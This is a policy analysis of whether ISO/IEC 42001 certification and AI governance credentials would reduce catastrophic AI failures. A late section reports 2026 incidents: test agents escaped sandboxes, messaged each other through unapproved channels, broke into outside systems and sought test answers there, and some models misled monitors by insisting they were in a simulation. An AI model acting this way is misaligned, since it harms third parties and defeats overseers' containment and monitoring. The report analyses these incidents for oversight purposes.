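Airlines also have commercial reasons to join. According to *Delving Into IOSA* (Rosenkrans, 2010), the US aviation regulator lets an American airline that sells a foreign partner's flights rely on the partner's registration instead of doing its own audit. Airlines that want such partnerships are likely to be larger and better run. Comparing the same airlines before and after they joined would be much more informative, especially if the comparison included similar airlines that joined later.

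### What the stronger systems had

INPO's reviewers know how to run a reactor and can tell whether a crew is coping with a simulated emergency. A general auditor who has to cover nine areas of working conditions is less likely to notice that a factory would be impossible to escape from. But expertise isn't enough by itself, since TÜV SÜD's engineers apparently had it and still certified a dam that later collapsed.

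Frequent visits seem less important than monitoring between them. INPO fully reviews each plant about every four years, with a smaller visit in between, but it receives data from the plants continuously. By contrast, nobody seems to have checked the Karachi factory between its audit and the fire.

Shared incident data also depends on someone investigating the incidents. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the accident reports they were required to produce for 2019–2023. In Africa, where accident rates are highest, the figure was only 19%. Sharing incident data is easier for nuclear plants, because there are fewer of them and they all report to the same organisation.

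Both the nuclear industry and the airlines answer to governments that can stop them operating. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill proposed a body like INPO for offshore drilling and described it as a supplement to government oversight, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. But a regulator must also check for the right risks. OSHA had inspected Texas City several times without recognising the risk of a catastrophe, and Brazil's mining regulator relied on stability declarations from auditors hired by the mining companies.

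The commission thought INPO worked partly because every nuclear company suffers if one plant has an accident. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that an industry's reputation "ultimately turn[s] on its lowest-performing members". This gives companies a reason to be strict with each other. The chemical industry had the same reason after Bhopal, but its Responsible Care programme went years without outside inspections. A shared reputation may therefore motivate companies to set up a strict system, but doesn't guarantee it.

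We can't tell from these cases how often certification works. The two failures are well known because so many people died, while a factory that unlocked its fire exits before an audit and later had a small fire would never make the news. Suppose 3,000 certified factories each have a one in 1,000 chance of a deadly fire every year. About three would have such a fire each year, and each fire would look like proof that the certificate is worthless, even if certification had halved the risk.

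The favourable cases, nuclear power and aviation, have the opposite problem. People study them because they are unusually safe. Both industries also have expensive equipment, highly trained staff and strong public pressure to avoid accidents, any of which could contribute more to their safety than the audits do.

Peer reviews don't catch everything either. In 2002, more than two decades after INPO was founded, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The following year, INPO began a programme of specialist visits to look for this kind of corrosion.

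## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and AI governance credentials certify?

An auditor certifying a company under ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether it manages its AI in an organised way, mostly by reading policies and records and interviewing staff. INPO's reviewers, by contrast, watch a reactor crew deal with a simulated emergency. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so a shop with a customer-service chatbot can get the same kind of certificate as a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models (a frontier developer).

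Like the workplace safety standards, ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, and it doesn't limit how much harm a company's products may do. The rulebook for its certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*, 2025), requires every certificate to state that the holder may not use it to label products, processes or services.

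### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which India has adopted word for word in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). An auditor works through roughly the following:

- **Clause 4 (context).** The company decides which of its activities the management system covers and what its role is for each AI system, such as developer, provider or user. It also lists what outsiders expect of it, and chooses which of those expectations to address.
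- **Clause 5 (leadership).** Top management writes an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. If the system covers only part of a company, "top management" means whoever runs that part, so the chief executive may not be involved.
- **Clause 6 (planning).** The company assesses its risks and decides what to do about them.
- **Clause 7 (support).** It provides money, competent staff and proper records.
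- **Clause 8 (operation).** It carries out the plans from clause 6, and repeats the assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes.
- **Clause 9 (evaluation).** It measures how well the system works, audits itself and reports the results to top management.
- **Clause 10 (improvement).** It corrects failures to meet the requirements and looks for their causes.

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) split these clauses into 159 audit questions. They point out that meeting all the requirements does not certify that a deployed AI system is safe or secure. To illustrate this, they scored an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. It met the requirement in 89.9% of the audit entries, but only 34.3% of those entries reached the researchers' "high assurance" category, which also depends on how consistently a company applies a practice and whether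 it monitors the results.

The company is fictional and the researchers wrote the scoring rules, so these percentages are not evidence about real certificate holders. Other reasonable definitions of high assurance gave figures from 22% to 46%. But the example shows how a company can satisfy an auditor with a practice that is too weak for the risk involved.

### The company sets its own risk criteria

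Clause 6 leaves the most important choice in the standard to the company, which must set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. In *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001 to identify and manage AI*, Adams reports that early adopters find AI risks more subjective than other risks, so two sensible companies could easily choose quite different criteria.

The company then assesses each risk, including the consequences for individuals and society, and compares it with the criteria. In a separate AI system impact assessment, the company considers how the system could affect people and society when it is deployed, used as intended, or misused in foreseeable ways. It must take the results into account in its risk assessment. A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives more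 detailed guidance and includes a section on foreseeable misuse.

The standard has to suit both shops and frontier developers, and no single limit would make sense for both, so it is understandable that companies set the criteria. The standard also expects them to combine it with their own sector's standards. Companies aren't completely free to choose, because their AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, such as the law, and their assessment process must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". But where no law or contract sets a limit, only the company's own limit applies.

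### The 38 controls

After assessing its risks, the company chooses measures to deal with them, which the standard calls controls. It must compare its choices with the 38 controls listed in Annex A to check that it hasn't left out anything necessary. The listed controls cover nine areas: policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of an AI system, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relationships with suppliers and customers.

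Twenty-five of the 38 controls explicitly require the company to document something, such as its test criteria or the origin of its data. One of the more useful exceptions is a process for staff to report concerns. The accompanying guidance recommends letting them do so anonymously and protecting them from reprisals.

None of the 38 controls is compulsory in itself. In a statement of applicability, the company lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can exclude a control if, for example, its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. A company with lax risk criteria can therefore justify a shorter list, although an auditor can challenge its reasoning.

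The certificate has to identify the version of the statement it is based on. A customer who wants to know what a certificate means should ask for that statement, which lists the company's controls, but the company decides when it is appropriate to share it.

### A model that could help with a biological weapon

Suppose a company suspects that a general-purpose model it has trained could usefully help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The table shows how the standard applies to this risk. A company meets a process requirement by doing something, such as carrying out an assessment, and a result requirement by achieving a particular outcome.

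| Stage | What the company must do | Process or result | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | State what the management system covers | Process | Whether this model is included |
| Risk criteria | Separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | Process | How much help with a weapon is too much |
| Impact assessment | Work out the consequences of foreseeable misuse | Process | How to test the model, and who tests it |
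| Risk assessment | Compare the risk with the criteria | Process | How likely an attack is |
| Treatment | Choose controls and get management to accept the remaining risk | Process | Which safeguards to use, and who signs |
| Release | Ensure that the model meets the requirements for release | Result | What those requirements are |
| After release | Monitor the safeguards and consider corrections if they fail | Process | What counts as failure, and what to change |

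The impact assessment is probably the most valuable stage. People have discussed this kind of misuse so widely that a frontier developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. An auditor who found no mention of it in the assessment would have good reason to report a fault. The guidance also recommends analysing how people could misuse a system, and consulting experts where necessary.

But neither the requirements nor the guidance mentions biological weapons, so the auditor would have to think of them. The standard's list of possible risk sources covers more ordinary problems, such as poor data, faulty hardware and bad maintenance. Its examples of misuse include election interference and deepfakes.

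The company also sets the criteria its model must meet. Suppose it asks people with little training to plan the difficult steps in making a weapon. Five out of 100 people succeed using only a search engine, and nine out of 100 succeed when they also have the model, an increase of 80%. A company whose criteria allow an increase of at most 50% would have to add safeguards or withhold the model, while one whose criteria allow the rate to double could release it as it is. Both companies could be certified, although their models are equally dangerous.

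A good auditor might object that the test is too small, since a difference between five and nine could easily be due to chance. The requirement for valid results supports that objection. But the standard doesn't specify a sample size or even require this kind of test, so a company could instead rely on a panel of experts who read the model's answers.

If the risk is too high by the company's own criteria, it has to choose a treatment. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, screen conversations with a second model, or restrict who gets access. None of these appears by name among the 38 controls, but the company must add controls if its treatment needs them. A designated manager then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

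The release control is one of the few places where the standard requires a result. The company must ensure that the model meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment, but the company also writes those requirements. If a model fails the company's documented tests, the guidance recommends reconsidering the model's intended use or performance requirements, or managing the shortcomings, but it doesn't include an instruction to withhold the model.

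Suppose that, a month after release, users discover a way to get round the model's refusals. The company must monitor whether its controls work, review any risk treatment that isn't working, and update its plan. If the controls don't work, the standard requires only that "corrective actions shall be considered". Annex A includes a plan for informing users about incidents, but the company has to tell the authorities only where a law or contract requires it.

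The standard covers misuse better than it covers loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. The guidance recommends human oversight, including reviewers who can override a system's decisions, and lists "controllability" as something to consider during development. This advice seems to be written for systems that make mistakes. A model that behaves well only while people are testing it would need different tests, which the standard doesn't require.

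### How the audit works

*ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025) describes the audit from the certifier's side. In Stage 1, which usually takes a day or two, the auditor reads the company's policies and other documents and judges whether it is ready for the full audit. Stage 2 takes about one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditors interview staff, observe how they work and collect evidence that the company does what its documents describe. The company gets the certificate after correcting any faults they find.

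The certificate is valid for three years. In the second and third years, auditors return for a shorter surveillance audit, which concentrates on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the controls. The company then needs another full audit to renew.

This timetable is rather slow for frontier developers, who can release several models between two audits. The company must reassess its risks when it makes significant changes, but the auditor might not look at the new assessment until months after a model's release. The auditor also receives nothing like the continuous data that INPO gets from nuclear plants.

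Sigman works for Schellman, an American certifier. In September 2024, Schellman announced that it was the first certifier accredited for this standard by ANAB, an American accreditation body (Schellman, 2024). Some companies had already got unaccredited certificates. According to Sigman, one organisation claimed to be the first certified even before the final draft of the standard had come out.

### What certifiers have to do

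ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, so the first certifiers worked without it. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO's general rulebook for certifiers.

Some of its safeguards are stricter than usual. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits. It also may not outsource the certification work, as RINA did when it subcontracted the factory inspection in Karachi. But the client chooses and pays its certifier, as it does for other ISO certificates.

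The requirements for auditors are less demanding. Each auditor needs a university-level education and four years of practical work in IT or data protection, as well as at least one year of work with AI. They also need at least 24 hours of training and recent experience auditing management systems. An audit team leader should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three audits under the information security standard are enough.

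The certifier must also define what the team needs to know about the client's technology and business. For a frontier developer, this could reasonably include expertise in biological weapons or in testing models for dangerous abilities. But ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't name either subject, and a year of work on fraud detection, for example, would satisfy its rule on AI experience. The team as a whole must know about risk assessment, data quality, bias and software development, which suggests the kinds of problem the standard's writers had in mind.

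Auditors might not see everything. Before the audit, the certifier asks the client whether any records, source code or raw data are too sensitive to show. It then decides whether it can audit adequately without them, and if it can't, the audit has to wait until the client provides access. This is a sensible rule, but it relies on the judgement of a certifier that is paid only if the audit takes place.

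### What the certificates of large AI companies cover

A certificate's scope matters even more for an AI company than for the refinery's contractor, because the same company may sell an office assistant and also train models that could help someone build a weapon.

Microsoft's certificates show how narrow a scope can be. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, assistants that use language models to help people write and analyse documents. Copilot first received the certificate in March 2025, and a second audit in 2026 found no faults and suggested no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether this is because Microsoft's system is excellent or because the auditors weren't very demanding, though Microsoft does make the certificate and audit report available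 through an online portal.

Microsoft has also had other products certified. In July 2025 it announced certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that gives customers access to AI models (Microsoft, 2025). By spring 2026 the list had grown to eight products, including GitHub Copilot and a medical assistant for radiologists, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*. So "Microsoft is certified" is true but doesn't specify which products are covered. A certificate for an assistant built on a language model is also little evidence of how anyone trained the model. The controls on suppliers require only that Microsoft have a process for checking that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI.

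OpenAI describes a much wider scope. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its management system covers its AI "products and models" for both consumers and businesses, and applies to OpenAI as a producer and provider of AI. The page displays a badge for ISO 42001 certification but gives no issue date. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July 2026, shows which products several other certificates and audits cover, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. (OpenAI also displays a badge from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, but that one is for a self-assessment.)

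Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also includes it, with a date of 21 October 2025. That is when the entry was created or renewed, not necessarily when the certifier issued the certificate. The entry describes the standard in general terms but doesn't state the certificate's scope, so a customer would learn very little from it about what the certificate covers.

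### Models that a company uses only internally

A model can cause harm before its release, for example if someone steals it or if the company lets it work on internal computers with too little supervision. ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to include unreleased models in the scope of its management system. The company's impact assessment must consider the consequences of developing AI systems, as well as of providing and using them, but only for systems within the scope the company has chosen.

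OpenAI's published wording doesn't make clear whether its certification covers unreleased models. "Products and models" could include them, and an AI producer is a company that develops AI, so it would be natural for the management system to cover a model that OpenAI is preparing for release. Coverage is less clear for a model that only OpenAI's own researchers use, because the standard treats using AI as a separate role and OpenAI's description mentions only the roles of producer and provider. Microsoft's scopes name commercial products, so they presumably don't cover internal experiments. Anthropic's registry entry doesn't show whether unreleased models are covered.

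A developer's full certificate and statement of applicability might show whether its certification covers unreleased models. Until the developer publishes wording that explicitly includes them, it would be unwise to assume that they are covered.

### How many certificates are there?

There is no reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Counting the entries in CertSearch, the public database for accredited certificates, would miss the unaccredited ones. Even a complete count wouldn't show how many companies or AI systems the certificates cover. Microsoft's eight products come from one company, and OpenAI describes a single management system for all of its consumer and business models.

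Certifiers report growing demand, some of it from large customers. Sigman mentions that Microsoft requires certification from certain suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. Some holders will therefore have got the certificate mainly to keep a contract, as with Cyber Essentials.

### The standard and the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a company complies with the EU's AI Act, because a well-organised company can still sell a system that breaks the law. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, explains that the Act regulates particular AI systems and the companies that provide or use them, while the standard covers how an organisation runs itself.

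The Act also specifies which uses are high-risk, such as AI for hiring or credit scoring, instead of leaving this to each company. The duties for most of these systems will apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws will apply from August 2028. General-purpose models have had separate rules since August 2025, and the most capable ones must meet extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as a model helping someone develop a biological weapon. A certificate doesn't replace these duties.

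ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, but this doesn't give it any special force under the Act. CEN, one of Europe's official standards bodies, approved it without changes on 13 March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). National standards bodies in 34 countries had to adopt it by September 2026. A company is legally presumed to comply with the Act only if it follows a *harmonised* standard, which is one that the European Commission has accepted for that purpose and cited in the EU's Official Journal. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality-management standard for the Act, prEN 18286, which they would probably not need if ISO/IEC 42001 were enough.

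A certified company may still find compliance easier, because it already has risk assessments, records and people responsible for them. Sigman claims no more than this, despite having an interest in selling audits.

In the United States, Colorado's original AI law recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

### Credentials for individuals

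Several organisations now certify people who govern, audit or secure AI systems. The best known credential is probably the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, launched Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) and Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) in 2025. Training companies also offer courses for ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors.

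| Credential | Who can apply | Examination | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | Anyone | 100 multiple-choice questions | Every two years, with 20 credits of further education |
| AAIA | People with ISACA's audit certificate or a comparable audit or accounting qualification | 90 multiple-choice questions | Further training in AI every year |
| AAISM | People who hold CISSP or ISACA's certificate for security managers | 90 multiple-choice questions | Further training in AI every year |
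| Lead auditor courses | Usually anyone | A test after about five days of teaching | Depends on the provider |

The AIGP examination covers the basics of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI. AAIA covers governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and auditing techniques. AAISM covers running a security programme for AI, managing risk, and technical safeguards. Lead auditor courses teach the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 and how to plan an audit, collect evidence, and report faults.

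None of the four credentials has dangerous capabilities or loss of control as a main subject. Questions about risk may touch on them, and a security manager who prevents the theft of a dangerous model reduces a catastrophic risk even if the syllabus doesn't describe the work that way. But someone could apparently pass any of the four without knowing how to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

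Entry requirements also affect what each credential can show. ISACA's two credentials require an earlier professional qualification, so they give employers some evidence of the holder's experience. AIGP and most lead auditor courses have no such requirement, so a recent graduate could pass by memorising the material. Completing a week-long lead auditor course doesn't qualify someone to lead a certification audit, because ISO/IEC 42006 also requires several years of work and practice in earlier audits.

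Reliable figures for how many people hold AI governance credentials are hard to find. Even with good figures, it would be hard to tell how many holders work at frontier developers, where their knowledge could affect a catastrophic risk, and how many advise ordinary companies on privacy law and software purchases.

### Is there any evidence on outcomes?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, or any of these individual credentials, lead to fewer AI incidents. This is partly because they are new. The first accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are about two years old, while the American study of OHSAS 18001 drew on 22 years of government injury records. There are also no equivalent records of AI incidents.

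The lack of measurement extends beyond certificates. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of how to hold people accountable for harm from language models, including through human oversight, documentation and organisational rules. It found that researchers had argued for most of these methods without measuring whether they work.

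## Would these certificates reduce catastrophic AI failures?

No published study links ISO/IEC 42001 or any individual AI credential to fewer AI incidents, so a forecast has to start from what the certificates require and how similar schemes have worked elsewhere. It can also draw on some direct experience, since two companies that hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates had serious incidents in 2026.

### The incidents of summer 2026

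In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses a computer to work through a task by itself.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, in test environments that should have had no internet access. The agents got out of these environments and exchanged messages through unapproved channels. Some then searched other organisations' systems for answers to their tests.

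The tests themselves contributed to the breach. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents tried increasingly risky approaches instead of giving up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

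OpenAI had an early warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed unapproved messages and internet access. But the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed the faults they found, and the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face about a week after the outage. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

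Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August it found a fourth, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and reports finding no others as serious.

In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that had built the tests. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but later found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pursued their task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that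 this was part of the exercise.

Both companies brought in outside investigators, including METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI also paused part of its training and put its largest planned run on hold.

The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss losses of control. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. Formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is unclear whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

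### Were the certificates in force, and did they cover the tests?

Both certificates were probably in force. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, and it would normally last until early 2028. StackPosture, a website that tracks companies' certificates, listed OpenAI's on 10 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach.

It is much less clear that the certificates covered the tests. OpenAI describes their scope as its consumer and business products and models. The model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so it seems to fall outside that scope. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and that model may well fall within the scope.

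Anthropic lists its certificate among the credentials for its commercial products. Schellman, which issued it, says its clients generally choose a scope around the systems their customers use, because customers are usually the ones asking for certification. Some of the Claude models tested were commercial, and the standard's controls cover testing during development, so an auditor could reasonably have looked at these tests. But nothing public shows that Schellman did, or that the scope required it.

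### Why the incidents tell us little about certification

If the certificates did cover the tests, whether the incidents count against certification would depend on how many incidents developers would have had without it. With an average of four a year per developer, the chance that two certified developers both have at least one incident in a year is about 75% if certification halves the rate and 96% if it does nothing. These chances are so close that the incidents would be little evidence either way.

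If uncertified developers average only one incident every two years, the same chances are 5% and 15%, and the incidents would be moderate evidence that certification doesn't halve the risk. We don't know which assumption is closer to the truth. Cameron points out in *When AI crosses the line* that nobody has said how often frontier models have crossed boundaries that their developers believed were closed.

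There is no useful comparison group either. Meta has also reported that one of its models broke into real systems during testing, but we can't compare certified and uncertified developers using only three companies that all reported incidents. Counting known incidents could even make a careful developer look worse, because a developer that never searches its records will have fewer to report. Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them, and the two affected organisations it first reached hadn't noticed anything. Organisations with Cyber Essentials similarly report more attacks, perhaps partly because they are better at noticing them.

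Supporters of certification can't claim the incidents as a success either. Both companies published unusually detailed accounts, which a management system should encourage. But Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and it doesn't credit an audit.

The incidents are more useful for showing what an auditor might have caught. In Anthropic's case, someone could have found the problem by trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment. An auditor who relied on documents would probably have missed it, because both companies believed the environment was sealed. OpenAI had tested its environment, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have had almost no chance of finding those flaws, but might have found that staff didn't know who could stop a test.

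### Three routes to catastrophe

A certificate is most likely to prevent a catastrophe if its requirements are relevant, if certification could spread a measure known to work, and if an auditor would notice when that measure was missing. Whether these conditions hold differs for deliberate misuse, loss of control and theft.

**Misuse.** The standard requires a developer to consider foreseeable misuse, so an auditor could ask about biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some safeguards seem to work fairly well. Anthropic found that the filters that block dangerous cyber requests on one of its released models would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. These results come from agents that went too far on a test, so they are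 weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a determined person who keeps looking for a way round them.

An auditor could easily notice that a developer had no filters, but an expert would have to attack the filters to find out that they were weak. The largest developers already use such safeguards on their released models, so certification would add little there, as with strict dental licences. It might help more at a smaller developer that has never thought about misuse.

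**Loss of control.** The standard's requirements for monitoring, human oversight and clear responsibilities are all somewhat relevant to this risk. Isolating a model and watching what it does also help. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company already had similar monitors, but it wasn't running them on these tests. An auditor could find such a gap by asking for a list of tests and checking which were monitored.

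It is much harder to know whether monitoring would work against a model capable of causing a catastrophe. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the worst one because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them. Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe either. If the developer's own specialists can't tell whether a model is safe, a visiting auditor with a year of AI experience is unlikely to do better.

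**Theft.** Someone who stole a dangerous model could remove its safeguards and use it freely. The security certificates address this risk more directly than ISO/IEC 42001, which barely covers it. Auditors can check that a developer limits access, installs updates and separates important systems, all of which help against ordinary attackers. These measures are less likely to stop a government's intelligence service, which may be the most capable thief a frontier developer faces.

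Limited scope is a problem here too. OpenAI's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the systems that support its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. That description doesn't mention research computers, but in July OpenAI's agents gained full control of a cluster of them. A thief would presumably be more interested in research systems, which hold the newest models, than in a customer's chat history.

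The following estimates are judgements of how much ISO/IEC 42001 certification would reduce each risk at a frontier developer, compared with the same developer without it. Each central estimate is the product of two guesses: the chance that certification makes the developer adopt or maintain an important measure it would otherwise lack, and the share of the risk that this measure removes. The first guess is 10% for all three risks. The second is 30% for misuse, 10% for loss of control and 20% for theft.

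| Route | Is there a measure known to work? | Would an auditor notice its absence? | Expected reduction in risk (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Partly: filters, refusals and limits on access | Yes if it is missing, probably not if it is weak | 3% (range 0–8%) |
| Loss of control | Isolation and monitoring for current models, nothing proven for much more capable ones | Sometimes | 1% (range 0–4%) |
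| Theft | Yes against ordinary attackers, less so against governments | Often, if research systems are in scope | 2% (range 0–6%) |

The estimate would be higher if developers neglected basic measures more often than assumed here. For example, if certification had a 25% chance of adding an important safeguard against misuse, the estimate would be 7.5%. But it would be hard to reach the 20% reduction that American workplaces may have achieved for ordinary injuries, because certification would have to add a measure that eliminates two-fifths of the risk at half of all developers.

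Individual credentials probably have even smaller effects. Medical examinations test knowledge that doctors use on patients, while the AI governance examinations barely cover catastrophic risks. The security credential could help a little against theft if it leads developers to hire better people than they otherwise would.

### How far can we rely on other industries?

One reason to expect more from certification in AI than these estimates suggest is that safety gains from OHSAS 18001 were larger in complex and tightly coupled operations, though the study used rough measures of complexity and coupling. OpenAI's agents are a good example of such an operation. When one agent found a way out, others learned of it through the shared messages and built on it before anyone intervened.

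The better reason is that ordinary management failures contributed to the OpenAI incident. The company has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or allow it to restart. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These rules don't require solving a hard scientific problem, and a management-system auditor is reasonably well qualified to check them. A few rules like these might have prevented the breach if they had led someone to act on the warning in May.

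But AI has no equivalent of the government injury records behind the workplace studies. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500, but that rate covers only one company's tests. There are also so few frontier developers that even a perfect register of incidents would take a very long time to show whether certificates reduce disasters.

AI models also change much faster than factories. Anthropic's four incidents, all from the first seven months of 2026, involved four different models. In a simulated version of one type of test, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time. An auditor who had carefully examined the earlier model would have learned little about the later ones. In OpenAI's case, only about two months passed between the first unapproved message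 and the breach, so a yearly audit could easily have fallen before or after the whole episode.

The most important difference is that midwives' instructors already had simple rules that worked, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe. A certificate can spread good practice only once somebody has worked out what it is. Some AI safety measures are also simple, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the tests had been properly isolated. But it calls making the models themselves behave well "unsettled science".

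The record from other industries therefore gives us some reason to expect certified companies to have fewer everyday AI failures, such as ignored complaints or unmonitored chatbots, but much less reason to expect fewer catastrophes.

### The case for certifying AI

Cihon and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, make one of the fullest cases for certifying AI. They start from the problem that outsiders can't tell whether a company follows the ethical principles it has published, much as buyers in Akerlof's used-car market can't tell good cars from bad ones. Certification could give companies a reason to adopt such principles and provide evidence that they have done so. They also warn that a company may adopt a certification programme in name only, or meet all its requirements without achieving its purpose.

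An earlier review of certification schemes found almost none for how a company manages AI, a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 has since filled. The review also advised schemes to emphasise governance requirements that will remain useful, such as ethics training for developers, and to update technical requirements as AI changes. This is sensible advice for a standard that takes years to write. However, the longest-lasting requirements tend to be general, and a rule specific enough to stop a particular catastrophe may be out of date within a year.

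Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification systems for machine learning*, compare AI certification with sustainability labels on goods such as coffee and timber. In both cases, buyers can't tell from the product how it was made, such as whether a farm paid its workers fairly or how a developer collected its data. Both kinds of product also have long supply chains. They contrast this with technical standards for networks, which companies follow because their devices won't connect otherwise. An AI model works just as well without a certificate, so the pressure to comply has to come from elsewhere.

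Their point about supply chains has held up well. One outside partner built the tests involved in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. A certificate that covered only the developer's own products would not have covered it. The article slightly overstates its case by treating this as an alternative to a failure of the models, since Anthropic's own assessment found both.

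The sustainability comparison works less well for a model's behaviour. An inspector can see how people work on a farm, but a model's danger may appear only in a situation nobody has tested. Surve and colleagues use a 2023 accident in San Francisco to raise a related objection to relying on ISO/IEC 42001. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then tried to pull over with the person still underneath. The robotaxi had lost track of where the pedestrian was, it chose the wrong manoeuvre, and remote staff couldn't intervene in time. An audit organised by the standard's clauses might reveal faults in the company's monitoring, but it wouldn't necessarily show which part of the robotaxi needed fixing.

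### False reassurance

Anthropic announced its certificate as "independent validation" of a comprehensive framework for managing risk. It mentioned rigorous testing and monitoring, and hoped the certificate would reassure the public of its commitment to AI safety. The announcement didn't state the certificate's scope, so it doesn't show whether an auditor checked how Anthropic tests its most dangerous models, though a reader could easily conclude that one had. Even if an auditor did check, the first of the four incidents happened a year later.

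Misplaced trust in a certificate does harm only if it changes what someone does. A company that chooses an office chatbot because it is certified probably loses little. The greater danger is that a government accepts the certificate in place of a more demanding check, as OSHA nearly did when it planned to let crane operators' certificates replace their employers' assessments.

Suppose certification reduces a developer's risk of catastrophe by 2%, and a serious government inspection would reduce it by 20%. Certification then does more harm than good if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing the inspection. Both reductions are invented, but the break-even point will be low whenever certification reduces risk much less than whatever it might replace.

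Having no common baseline also causes problems. Some companies would never assess their AI systems or decide who is responsible for them unless ISO/IEC 42001 required it. A common baseline could also be useful for suppliers. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. If every developer writes its own requirements, a small testing company may have to satisfy several different sets, and a careless developer may not write any.

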